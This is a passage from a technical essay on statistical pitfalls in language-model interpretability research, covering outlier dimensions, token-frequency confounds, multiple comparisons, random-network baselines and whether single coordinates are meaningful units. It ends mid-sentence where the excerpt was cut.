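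Macocco and colleagues note that many dimensions outside the outlier group also correlate strongly with frequency, but they didn't ablate those. If zeroing them had little effect, searching by correlation alone would produce many false leads. An effect as large as that of zeroing the outliers would mean that large activations are less important than they seem. Ablating random dimensions is a weak substitute for this test because most of them have small activations.

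### When large activations do little

The four outliers in opt-13b have the largest activations relative to the rest of the layer in any of the eight models, averaging 29 standard deviations above the mean. Zeroing them lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points and raised the number of distinct predictions by about 1,100. Their combined contribution to the logit of the token they seemed to favour was almost zero. Someone looking for important dimensions by activation size would therefore start with four that have only a modest effect.

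Their correlations with frequency were also weak, so in this model the correlations were not misleading, even though the size of the activations was. This supports using correlation as a screen, but it is only one case. A second model, gemma-9b, gives only partial support, with six outliers whose contributions also nearly cancel.

Stable-12b is harder to explain. Zeroing its outliers reduced accuracy more than in any other model, but it also cut the number of distinct predictions by more than three-quarters and made the model favour common words more. A researcher who measured only accuracy would have taken stable-12b for the clearest example of the mechanism in pythia-12b.

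Even in pythia-12b, the preference for common words doesn't depend entirely on outliers. At step 500 of training, the model predicted only 667 distinct tokens and greatly overused words such as "the", "that" and "and". It had just one outlier dimension then, and zeroing it made almost no difference. Removing the outliers noticeably reduced accuracy only after several thousand steps. The model evidently learned to favour common words in some other way first, and the outliers became partly responsible for the preference later.

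### The opposite result in BERT

In an earlier study, *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022), Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues found that removing outlier dimensions made a model predict common words *more* often. They worked mainly with BERT, a 2018 model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. BERT-base has two outlier dimensions, 308 and 381. Disabling both, by setting 48 of the model's 110 million parameters to zero, reduced its accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. When the researchers hid 15% of the words in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences, the damaged model filled the gaps with more common words and fewer rare ones than the intact model did.

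Macocco and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. They studied models that predict the next token from the preceding text, while BERT reads in both directions, and the two groups defined outliers differently. Puccetti and colleagues looked for large parameters at the same coordinate throughout the model, and counted a dimension as an outlier only if disabling it did at least five times as much damage to accuracy as usual. So the large drop in accuracy partly results from how Puccetti and colleagues chose the dimensions.

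Where the intervention is made may also matter. Puccetti and colleagues disabled their dimensions in every layer, which disturbs the whole computation, while Macocco and colleagues changed only the last step. Models tend to predict common words when their predictions are uncertain, so a badly disrupted model might predict them regardless of what the disabled dimensions did. This could also explain the stable-12b result, but nobody seems to have tested it.

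For each layer, Puccetti and colleagues measured the Pearson correlation between the size of the activation at an outlier dimension and how common the input token at that position was in the training text. Both outlier dimensions, 308 and 381, had much higher correlations than random dimensions. For dimension 381, the correlation was highest in layers 4 to 6, where disabling it also did the most damage. For dimension 308, the correlation was high in the early layers and low in the late ones, but disabling it did more damage to word prediction in the late layers. Using the correlation to find the layers where each dimension matters would therefore have worked for 381 but not for 308.

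They then tested whether token frequency causes outliers to form by training three smaller BERT models on altered text. The first model's text had a special marker after every sentence, and disabling the model's most important outlier reduced accuracy from 79.6% to 66.9%. In the second model's text, markers were about a tenth as common, and disabling the top outlier reduced accuracy from 79.2% to 47.4%. For the third model, they kept the sentence markers but replaced many common words with random rare ones, and disabling the top outlier only reduced accuracy from 76.8% to 74.4%.

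This supports the idea that outliers depend on uneven word frequencies, and it is better evidence than any correlation in the paper because Puccetti and colleagues changed the frequencies directly. But swapping words at random also made the text less coherent and the model worse. They acknowledge that a generally weaker model might have had less performance to lose.

### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues tested the last layer's MLP neurons more directly for an effect on common words. A "token frequency neuron", unlike an entropy neuron, raises or lowers each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of that token's frequency.

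To identify them in Pythia 410M, the researchers first defined a frequency direction, $v$, with one entry for each token: the logarithm of the token's frequency minus the average of those logarithms. They then set a neuron to its mean activation, as they had with the entropy neurons, and adjusted the new logits so that their component along the frequency direction was the same as before:

$$\tilde{l} = l' + \frac{l \cdot v - l' \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

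Here $l$ is the original list of logits, $l'$ is the list after the ablation, and $\tilde{l}$ is the adjusted list. The remaining change in loss is the part of the neuron's effect that doesn't come from making common tokens more or less likely.

Suppose three tokens, ordered from common to rare, have original logits of 3, 1 and 0, and let $v = (1, 0, -1)$. If ablating a neuron changes the logits to 2, 1 and 1, their dot product with $v$ falls from 3 to 1. The adjustment adds $v$ and restores the original logits, so the neuron works entirely through frequency. If ablating another neuron changes the logits to 3, 0 and 0, the dot product is still 3, so the adjustment changes nothing and none of that neuron's effect comes from frequency.

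In Pythia 410M, the adjustment removed a substantial part of the effect of the five neurons Stolfo and colleagues examined most closely. They found similar neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, the model Slonski studied. Macocco and colleagues suggest that these neurons and the outlier dimensions may be parts of the same mechanism, but this idea remains to be tested.

When neuron 417 in layer 23, one of the five, becomes more active, the model's output moves closer to the plain token frequencies and the model becomes less confident. The neuron's output weights suppress common words, though its effect could easily be misread as promoting them. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model already tends to predict common words more often than they occur, so moving towards their true frequencies means suppressing them.

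### A few enormous activations

Outlier dimensions have large values on most inputs. Models also produce *massive activations*, which are far larger but occur only at a few positions, often the first token. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these values can dominate any statistic based on variance. In the middle layers of the models they studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. This direction is a weighted combination of coordinates, so their figures don't describe one activation dimension, but massive activations in a single coordinate can dominate its variance-based statistics too.

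In the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, the position of a token's vector along this direction had an absolute Pearson correlation of more than 0.999 with the vector's length. The absolute value of that position also had a rank correlation of about 0.54 with the frequency of the input token. Despite this second correlation, almost all the information about frequency that a linear method can read at that layer lies outside this direction. When Delisle and Tan used a straight line to predict the logarithm of frequency from the position, it explained just 0.2% of the variance. The full activation vector explained 92.6%, and it did equally well with this direction removed.

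A few enormous values can make a rank correlation and a straight-line fit disagree this much. For example, if nine tokens have activations from 1 to 9 and equal log frequencies, and a tenth has an activation of 1,000 and a log frequency of 5, the rank correlation is 0.85. The Pearson correlation is 0.008, because the tenth token accounts for nearly all the variance in activation. In this direction of Pythia-1.4B, taking the absolute value before ranking may also account for some of the difference.

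The rank correlation with frequency also depends on token position. It was −0.62 among first tokens and about 0.55 at all other positions. Delisle and Tan also tested how the direction affects the output. When they replaced its value at every token with the overall average, the model's loss rose from 3.15 to 3.69, but when they used the average for tokens at the same position, it rose only to 3.29. Most of the increase therefore came from losing information about position, and in GPT-2 nearly all of it did. A researcher who relied on the correlation of 0.54 would have emphasised frequency instead.

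Massive activations also distort the choice of SAE features. An SAE can reproduce the dominant direction with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and cancel out in all other directions. Which combination it learns depends on the random start of training. Removing one of these features upsets the cancellation and harms the output, so the feature appears important. Of the 50 features in GPT-2 that did the most damage when removed, an average of 47 had no counterpart in a second SAE trained on the same data, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output, the share of the top 50 with a counterpart rose from 5.5% to 73%. The problem was much smaller in Gemma-2-2B, the main model in the steering study by Cho and colleagues, where 87% of the top 50 had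 a counterpart even without the correction.

A useful precaution is to compute a single dimension's correlation both with and without the first token of each text. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, so some models also require excluding other tokens with massive activations.

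### Controlling for frequency

The simplest control is to record the probability of the same token on every prompt, as the hackathon team did with " an". The token's overall frequency is then constant and can't explain why its probability changes. But the prompts may still differ in how likely they make common words, and a dimension that tracks this will correlate with the probability of " an". The researcher should therefore repeat the calculation for several other tokens that are about as common. Ending every prompt with the same token also holds the frequency of the latest input fixed.

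Many studies need different answers on different prompts. Researchers can then match the answers on frequency, for instance by comparing capital cities whose names appear about equally often in the training text. They should count tokens instead of words, because a rare word can begin with a common token. In Macocco and colleagues' study, the tokens that the outlier dimensions favoured included " D" and " un", which often begin longer words.

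If matching would leave too few prompts, the researcher can compute a partial correlation that adjusts for the logarithm of the answer's frequency. The logarithm is the right scale because a model that ignored its prompt would give each token a probability equal to its frequency, and its logits would then be

$$z_t = \log f(t) + \text{constant}$$

The adjustment should use the frequency of the correct answer, or of some other token chosen in advance. A dimension that pushes the model towards common words changes which token ranks first, so adjusting for the frequency of the top-ranked token could hide a real effect, as adjusting for entropy can. This makes studies that record the probability of the top-ranked token, as Slonski's did, particularly awkward to adjust.

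Token frequencies are often estimates. Macocco and colleagues used WikiText because the training data of most of their models isn't public, but a token's frequency on Wikipedia may differ a good deal from its frequency in computer code or web forums. Controlling for an inaccurate estimate leaves some of the confounding in place.

Researchers could also use Stolfo and colleagues' frequency direction, $v$. For each prompt, they would remove the component of the logits along $v$, then correlate the activation with the difference between the adjusted logits of two candidate answers. This requires no intervention on the model, and a general tilt towards common tokens could no longer produce the correlation. In the four-token example, the supposed "the" dimension affects the logits only along $v$, so its correlation with the adjusted difference between "the" and "Paris" would disappear.

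## Picking the strongest of thousands of correlations

Controlling for difficulty and token frequency doesn't help if a correlation arose by chance, and chance correlations are more likely to turn up when a researcher searches a whole model. If a model has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, a researcher who correlates every dimension at every layer with the output probability and reports the strongest result has run 131,072 tests.

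### The best of 131,072 noise dimensions

The statistician Ronald Fisher found a transformation that makes it easy to work out how large a correlation chance can produce:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

If the activation and the output probability are unrelated and roughly normally distributed, then $z$ over $n$ independent prompts is approximately normal with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, which is 0.146 for 50 prompts.

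In a normal distribution, about one value in 131,072 lies more than 4.48 standard deviations from the mean. If all the dimensions were independent noise, we should expect about one of them to have an absolute $z$ above $4.48 \times 0.146$, or about 0.65, which corresponds to an absolute $r$ of about 0.57. Fisher's approximation is slightly low this far into the tail, and an exact calculation gives 0.59. With 1,000 prompts, this threshold for $r$ drops to 0.14.

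| Prompts | Absolute $r$ that one noise dimension, chosen in advance, exceeds 5% of the time | Absolute $r$ to expect from the best of 131,072 noise dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The strongest correlation produced by chance would reach 0.7, the size Slonski reported, only if there were as few as about 30 prompts. Cho and colleagues searched even more features, but with around 4,000 questions, the strongest chance correlation would be only about 0.07, far below their 0.40 for MMLU. A large enough set of independent prompts therefore nearly removes the risk of mistaking noise for a real correlation.

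The number of dimensions matters much less. With 50 prompts, the largest chance correlation is 0.49 when searching a single layer of 4,096 dimensions and 0.57 when searching all 32 layers. This is useful because real dimensions aren't independent. Each block only adds to the residual stream, so a coordinate often has a similar value at layers 13 and 14. If the 131,072 dimensions varied only as much as 4,096 independent ones would, the right figure would be 0.49. The distribution of the largest chance correlation depends on how the candidates correlate with each other, which the researcher has to estimate from the data (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015, *Are Discoveries Spurious?*).

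Correlated dimensions also make false positives come in groups. If a coordinate correlates with the output by chance at layer 13, it will probably do so at layers 12 and 14 too. High correlations across neighbouring layers are therefore weak evidence that the relationship isn't due to chance.

### The dead salmon

Neuroscientists faced the same problem with brain scans, which divide the brain into thousands of small cubes called voxels. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested 8,064 voxels for a difference in signal between the photographs and periods of rest. Sixteen voxels showed a difference at $p < 0.001$, some in a cluster inside the brain cavity.

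We would expect about eight voxels to pass by chance, and sixteen isn't surprising when neighbouring voxels share noise. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at a threshold as loose as 0.25. Leaving out this correction was a common mistake. In a longer version of the paper, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of 260 relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had left it out.

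An ordinary p-value for the best dimension in a model is misleading because it ignores the search that found the dimension. With 50 prompts, an $r$ of 0.57 has a p-value of roughly 1 in 130,000, which is how often a single noise dimension, chosen in advance, would correlate at least this strongly. But the best of 131,072 noise dimensions would do so in about 63% of searches. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which raises the required $r$ to about 0.63. The correction remains valid when the dimensions are correlated, but it becomes stricter than necessary and can discard real effects. A common alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass.

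Bennett and colleagues distinguish false positives from cases where selection inflates a real correlation. Suppose 100 dimensions each have a true correlation of 0.30 with the output. In a sample of 50 prompts, luck will raise some of the measured correlations and lower others, and the highest will be around 0.57. On new prompts, that dimension's correlation will drop to about 0.30. Correcting the p-value doesn't fix the overestimate, because the correlation is real.

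### When 1,000 prompts count as 31

Fisher's formula assumes that each prompt is a separate piece of evidence. Researchers often generate prompts by filling in a template, such as "The capital of ___ is", and prompts from one template tend to have similar activations and similar output probabilities. For templates with $m$ prompts each, a rough correction is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho_a\,\rho_p}$$

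where $\rho_a$ is the correlation between the activations of two prompts from the same template, and $\rho_p$ is the same for their output probabilities. Survey statisticians use a similar correction when they sample people in clusters, such as schools. With 1,000 prompts from 20 templates and both correlations at 0.8, the denominator is $1 + 49 \times 0.64$, or about 32, so the prompts count as only 31. The largest chance correlation over the whole model is then about 0.69 instead of 0.14.

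A few extreme activations can have a similar effect. For example, across 49 prompts, the activation might have a standard deviation of 1 and the output probability a standard deviation of 0.05, with no correlation between them. On a 50th prompt, the activation is 20 above its average on the other 49, and the probability is 0.80 above its average on them. Across all 50 prompts, $r$ is 0.86, entirely because of the last one.

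Coincidences of this kind are likely in a large search. If 1% of the 131,072 dimensions each have an extreme activation on one prompt, chosen at random for each dimension, then about 26 of those activations will fall on the prompt with the unusual probability. All 26 dimensions will have an absolute $r$ of around 0.86, much higher than the 0.57 expected from Fisher's formula. Recomputing $r$ without the most extreme prompts will show which correlations depend on those prompts. Using a rank correlation also reduces the effect of extreme values, but Oikarinen and colleagues found that it is a poor measure for units that are rarely active.

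### Repeating the search

The most direct protection is to choose the dimension on one set of prompts and measure its correlation on another. The second set is used for only one test, so the ordinary p-value is valid and selection can't inflate $r$. With 50 new prompts, a correlation above 0.28 would be unlikely by chance. All the prompts from a template should go into the same set, since otherwise near-copies will appear in both. If the dimension fails, the researcher can't test another candidate on the same prompts as if it were the first.

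When there are too few prompts to divide, the researcher can shuffle the output probabilities among the prompts, repeat the whole search, and note the largest absolute $r$. Doing this many times shows what the search finds when there is nothing to find. The activations stay as they were, so correlated dimensions and extreme values affect the shuffled searches just as they affect the real one. The model doesn't have to run again. If $B$ is the number of shuffles and $k$ is the number that match or beat the real result, the p-value is

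$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

Twenty shuffles can therefore give a p-value as low as 0.048, and 100 can give 0.0099.

Shuffling prompts one by one breaks up the templates and makes chance correlations look smaller than they are. If the templates have equal numbers of prompts, the researcher can swap whole blocks of outputs between them instead. Shuffling consecutive tokens in a passage causes the same problem. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) compares brain recordings with language-model activations. It shifts the recorded responses circularly, which breaks their alignment with the text but keeps nearly all of them in order.

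Resampling can also show whether the choice of dimension is stable. The researcher draws whole templates at random, with replacement, and repeats the search on each new sample. If a different dimension comes first nearly every time, there is little reason to single out any one of them.

It also helps to publish the correlations of all the dimensions, not just the best. For 50 prompts and pure noise, they should cluster around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14. If hundreds of dimensions exceed 0.65, an $r$ of 0.70 is not due to chance, but it doesn't make that dimension special. Something that affects much of the model, such as prompt difficulty, would explain the correlation more naturally than a special role for that dimension. A related check is to search an equal number of random directions in activation space. If the best of them does as well as the best coordinate, the result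 gives no reason to single out that coordinate.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a method that allows for correlations between the candidate features. Each feature gets a synthetic "knockoff", which has the same pattern of correlations with the other features but adds no information about the label. A feature passes only if a classifier gives it sufficiently more weight than its knockoff. Enkhbayar tested 512 of the most active SAE features at one layer of Pythia-70M, using whether film reviews were positive or negative as the label and aiming for at most 10% false discoveries. Of the 512 features, 129 passed.

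Enkhbayar concludes that the other three-quarters are noise or spurious correlations. This goes too far, because a feature can also fail if its effect is small or another feature carries the same information. The 10% limit also depends on modelling the features' distribution well, and Enkhbayar treated them as normally distributed, which is doubtful for features that are often exactly zero. Because the labels describe the text, passing shows that a feature is associated with sentiment, but not whether or how the model uses it.

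### Untrained networks

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) gave 300 IMDb film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive or negative, even though the model had learned nothing. A probe trained on the activations also predicted this better than chance.

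Méloux and colleagues tested the probe on reviews it hadn't seen, so multiple comparisons can't explain its accuracy as they explain the salmon result, even though there were many directions to choose from. A more likely explanation is that a random network still gives different words different vectors, and words such as "terrible" help predict a review's sentiment.

Méloux and colleagues therefore propose isolating what training added by comparing a trained network with random versions of itself, using the p-value formula above with random networks in place of shuffles. In a larger test with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The researchers note that the other layers may still contain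 the information, because much of it is present in the token vectors from the start and survives random layers.

In a third test, they predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. This time they kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the later blocks. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. The random blocks lowered this to about 38%, while the trained blocks raised it slightly, and by the final layers the trained model was clearly ahead. Keeping the token vectors therefore tests what the blocks contribute, whereas randomising everything tests for anything the model learned.

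Researchers who study output probability have to adapt the method because an untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, which makes its own outputs of little use. They can instead correlate the untrained network's activations with the trained model's probabilities for the same prompts. If the best dimension in the untrained network reaches an $r$ of 0.6, the same value in the trained model could come from the wording of the prompts alone.

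Random networks can also produce features that look meaningful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. A language model described the features and was scored on how well it could use the descriptions to recognise where each feature was active. In many settings, the scores were close to those for trained models, although the gap was wider for small models. However, features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A dimension that responds neatly to one word is therefore weaker evidence of learned computation than one that responds to an idea expressed in many words.

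### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues think that better tests against chance are only a start. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and stated alternatives. The researcher would specify which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are candidates, and how to measure error. The best explanation $e$ is then the one with the smallest average error:

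$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D\big(\text{network's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q\big)\right]$$

Here $q$ is a question drawn from the chosen set and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. A question can be about what the network does on ordinary inputs or about what happens when someone changes part of it.

Several explanations may tie for the smallest error. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Either node reproduces the output perfectly when the other is switched off, so more data of this kind can't distinguish between "A does it", "B does it" and "both do it". But if a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1 even though B is still 0, which rules out "B does it". Setting B to 1 instead rules out "A does it".

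Both nodes would also correlate perfectly with the output, so a search by correlation would have to pick one arbitrarily. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the explanations that the evidence can't distinguish between. For a search over dimensions, that would mean listing every dimension whose correlation is statistically indistinguishable from the strongest.

One objection is that the failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. Méloux and colleagues reply that many fixes so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies introduced case by case. They exempt exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. That exemption seems right. It would cover a researcher who uses correlation to find candidates for intervention, but not one who publishes the top candidate as a finding.

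### A correlation that replicates for the wrong reason

If a dimension's correlation holds up on enough new prompts, it no longer matters how many other dimensions the researchers searched. But replication can't rule out a confound, because a correlation caused by a confound will replicate just as reliably as one caused by a mechanism. For example, Aswal and colleagues replicated the patterns in latent reasoning models, but the same patterns appeared in the controls.

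In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 Small 300 prompts like the one about Mary and John, and it failed to name the recipient on 61. For each of 24,576 SAE features, they averaged the activation over the prompt's last three tokens and compared failures with successes. After a strict correction for multiple tests, 146 features still differed significantly. The difference for the top feature, number 17,491, is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.76 between its activation and failure. In a search of this size, the strongest correlation expected from noise alone is only about 0.23.

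The feature's automatic label was about cryptographic keys. In each prompt, one of eight objects, including "the keys", changed hands, and the feature barely activated on the other seven. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. These counts give a correlation of 0.76 between the phrase's presence and failure, so the feature predicted failure no better than the phrase did.

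Putting all of each object's prompts in the same half of a split would have exposed the problem. A random split would not have, because "the keys" would have appeared in both halves and the correlation would have held up. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated new prompts with five random seeds, the model failed on at least 75% of the "keys" prompts every time, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one of the five runs. The top ten features in the original search had been almost tied, probably because many features respond to "the keys". Removing feature 17,491 from the model's activations didn't help it answer the 45 "keys" prompts, where the number of correct answers went from three to two.

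## Whether one dimension is the right unit

Anyone who searches a model one coordinate at a time assumes that single coordinates are meaningful units. This assumption is much safer for some parts of a model than for others, because a coordinate's correlation with the output depends on the choice of axes.

Suppose a token's logit is the sum of two coordinates, $y = x_1 + x_2$, which vary independently and each have a variance of 1. The logit has a variance of 2, and its covariance with each coordinate is 1, so each correlation is

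$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 \times 2}} \approx 0.71$$

Now turn the axes by 45 degrees and describe the same activations with two new coordinates:

$$u = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$u$ and $v$ also have a variance of 1 and don't correlate with each other. But the logit is now $\sqrt{2}\,u$, so $u$ has a correlation of 1 with it and $v$ has a correlation of 0. Changing the axes doesn't change the model's logit on any prompt. Yet a researcher would report two fairly important dimensions with the first pair of axes, and one decisive dimension and one irrelevant one with the second.

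When coordinates are independent and have equal variance, the squares of their correlations with a logit that is a linear function of them add up to 1. Rotating the axes changes only how that total is divided among them. If 4,096 coordinates contribute equally and together determine the logit exactly, each has a correlation with it of only $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016. Distinguishing a correlation that small from zero would take about 16,000 prompts, even for a single coordinate chosen in advance.

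### Neurons and residual coordinates

The axes of an MLP's hidden layer matter because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Rotating a layer of neurons therefore changes what the model computes. This makes useful quantities more likely to line up with single neurons during training, but doesn't guarantee it.

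The residual stream has no such function. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that every block reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix, so one can rotate the stream and adjust the matrices to compensate. The model should then represent a quantity along a more or less random direction, with only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size on each of $d$ coordinates. LayerNorm complicates this a little, since it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and rescales each one separately. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a 200-million-parameter model with a normalisation step that treats all directions alike. It performed as well as the standard version, and its loss barely changed when they rotated the finished model at random.

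But the residual coordinates of real models don't look arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues found that in a typical layer of one model with ordinary LayerNorm, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. They measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are common. If the axes were arbitrary, the coordinates of each token's vector should have a kurtosis of about 3. The measured value was far higher, and it fell to 3 when they used randomly rotated axes for the same activations. Changing LayerNorm didn't remove the extreme values, and further tests made rounding errors an unlikely cause. They thought the most likely cause was Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the weights during training.

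Adam divides the update to each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient. On the first step, this turns a gradient of (4, 1) into an update proportional to (1, 1), which points in a different direction. If the axes were rotated so that the gradient lay along one of them, the update would follow the gradient. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that this has lasting effects inside attention heads. Singh started two transformers that computed the same function but had differently rotated axes in their heads. They stayed equivalent under plain gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam.

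Two groups have since tested Adam's role in the residual stream. Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which treats all directions alike. Kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the normal value with Adam but stayed near it with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found a kurtosis of 140 in versions of GPT-2 trained with Adam and about 3 in those trained with SGD. They then built a version of Adam that keeps its records along rotated axes. This version and a change to the attention blocks together reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the model worse.

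Kaul and colleagues suspect that the extreme coordinates are a by-product of the optimiser, Adam, and don't correspond to anything meaningful in the text. They seem right about the optimiser, but Macocco and colleagues linked outlier dimensions to common tokens, which shows that a trained model can come to rely on a by-product. The evidence about Adam also mostly concerns a few extreme coordinates, so it gives little reason to expect the hundreds of ordinary ones to have a meaning.

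The residual stream of Pythia 1B has 2,048 coordinates. If confidence lay in a random direction and the coordinates were independent, each would have a correlation with confidence of only about 0.02. Slonski found a correlation of −0.7 for coordinate 1668, so at least one of those assumptions must be wrong. Training may have aligned confidence with that coordinate, or the coordinates may not be independent, in which case many others could correlate with confidence about as strongly. The correlations of the other 2,047 coordinates would help to distinguish these explanations.

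### How few dimensions carry a token's average probability

One study has measured how unevenly the dimensions share the work of setting output probabilities, though it did so across tokens instead of prompts. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, studied the rows of the unembedding matrix. Each token $w$ has one row, $E_w$, called its output embedding, and its logit is the dot product of that row with the final residual vector $h$. If the vocabulary is large and the logits don't vary too much, then

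$$-\log \alpha_w \approx A \cdot E_w + B, \qquad A = -\bar{h}$$

where $\alpha_w$ is the token's average probability over many texts, $\bar{h}$ is the average final vector, and $B$ is roughly the same for every token. So the logarithm of a token's average probability should be close to a weighted sum of the coordinates of its embedding.

Researchers averaged each token's output probability over 8,192 Wikipedia passages, then fitted a weighted sum of coordinates to the log-probabilities across the vocabulary. The fit explained 89% of the variance for GPT-2, 86% for Pythia 2.8B and 88% for GPT-J. Only a few coordinates had both a steep slope in the fit and a strong rank correlation with average probability.

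Each data point in this analysis is a token, with a fixed weight and an average probability. A dimension can therefore matter in this analysis even if its activation doesn't correlate with output probability across prompts. For example, a dimension with a large constant activation would have a steep slope here, because $A$ is the average activation with its sign reversed, but a constant can't correlate with anything. The study therefore isn't evidence that a few activations explain why the model is more confident on one prompt than another.

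Cho, Sakai and colleagues then set coordinates of the output embeddings to zero, starting with those that had the flattest slopes. They could remove 30% to 40% of them before the generated text became clearly different from the original. Removing the steepest first did severe damage almost at once. The coordinates evidently don't contribute equally, unlike those in the example with 4,096 coordinates. But although the great majority correlated only weakly with average probability, fewer than half could be removed without clearly changing the text. Many weakly correlated coordinates must therefore be useful, presumably because they help determine which token the models generate on particular prompts.

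They also edited the embeddings of ten randomly chosen tokens to make each token up to 20 times more or less likely on average. To multiply a token's average probability by $s$, they changed its embedding so that $A \cdot E_w$ fell by $\log s$, and made most of the change on coordinates with steep slopes. In GPT-2, the result typically missed the target by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 3 without the edit. In GPT-2 XL, it missed by a factor of about 1.9. They count this as evidence of causation, which is fair but not very surprising, because the model multiplies these weights directly into the logit, so the edit had to raise or lower it. The experiment mainly shows that the approximation still works reasonably well for large changes.

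### Neurons with several meanings

Even where the architecture favours single axes, one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to use the same neurons for different concepts. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* traces the evidence back to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that neurons in image networks were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. In 2020, Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Labels can hide this variety, and *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) reports several distinct concepts for a unit that earlier work had labelled with just one.

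If a neuron responds to several kinds of text, its correlation with an output depends on the mix of prompts. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 1 on prompts about cricket and prompts containing legal citations, and 0 on all others. The probability of "wicket" might be 0.3 on the cricket prompts and 0 on the rest.

| Cricket prompts | Legal prompts | Other prompts | $r$ with the probability of "wicket" |
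|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.33 |

The neuron and its effect on "wicket" are the same in all three rows. A researcher who had sampled only sports reports and novels would not learn that the neuron also responds to legal citations. Repeating the test on more prompts of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, so $r$ is worth reporting separately for different types of text.

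One can also try to separate a neuron's meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several language-model agents to sort a neuron's activations into distinct concepts, and in three models the resulting descriptions matched the activations better than single summaries did. A more common approach is to study directions instead of neurons. The best known are SAE features, which are supposed to have one meaning each. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) presents learned features as a promising alternative for this reason. Bau and colleagues' results also favor directions, since erasing five SVCCA directions did nearly as much damage as erasing 50 single coordinates.

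A direction can fit noise more easily than a single coordinate can, because there are infinitely many directions to choose from. With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 prompts, some weighted sum of the coordinates will almost always match the output probabilities exactly, even if random numbers replace the probabilities. A researcher who fits a direction therefore needs many more prompts, and has to test the direction on prompts that weren't used to fit it.

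### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a direct comparison to challenge the view, held by many researchers by 2025, that neurons are too muddled to be useful units. They looked for circuits, small sets of units that reproduce a behaviour of the whole model. In their main test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They scored each output by the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one.

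To test a circuit, they set all the units outside it to their average activations and computed

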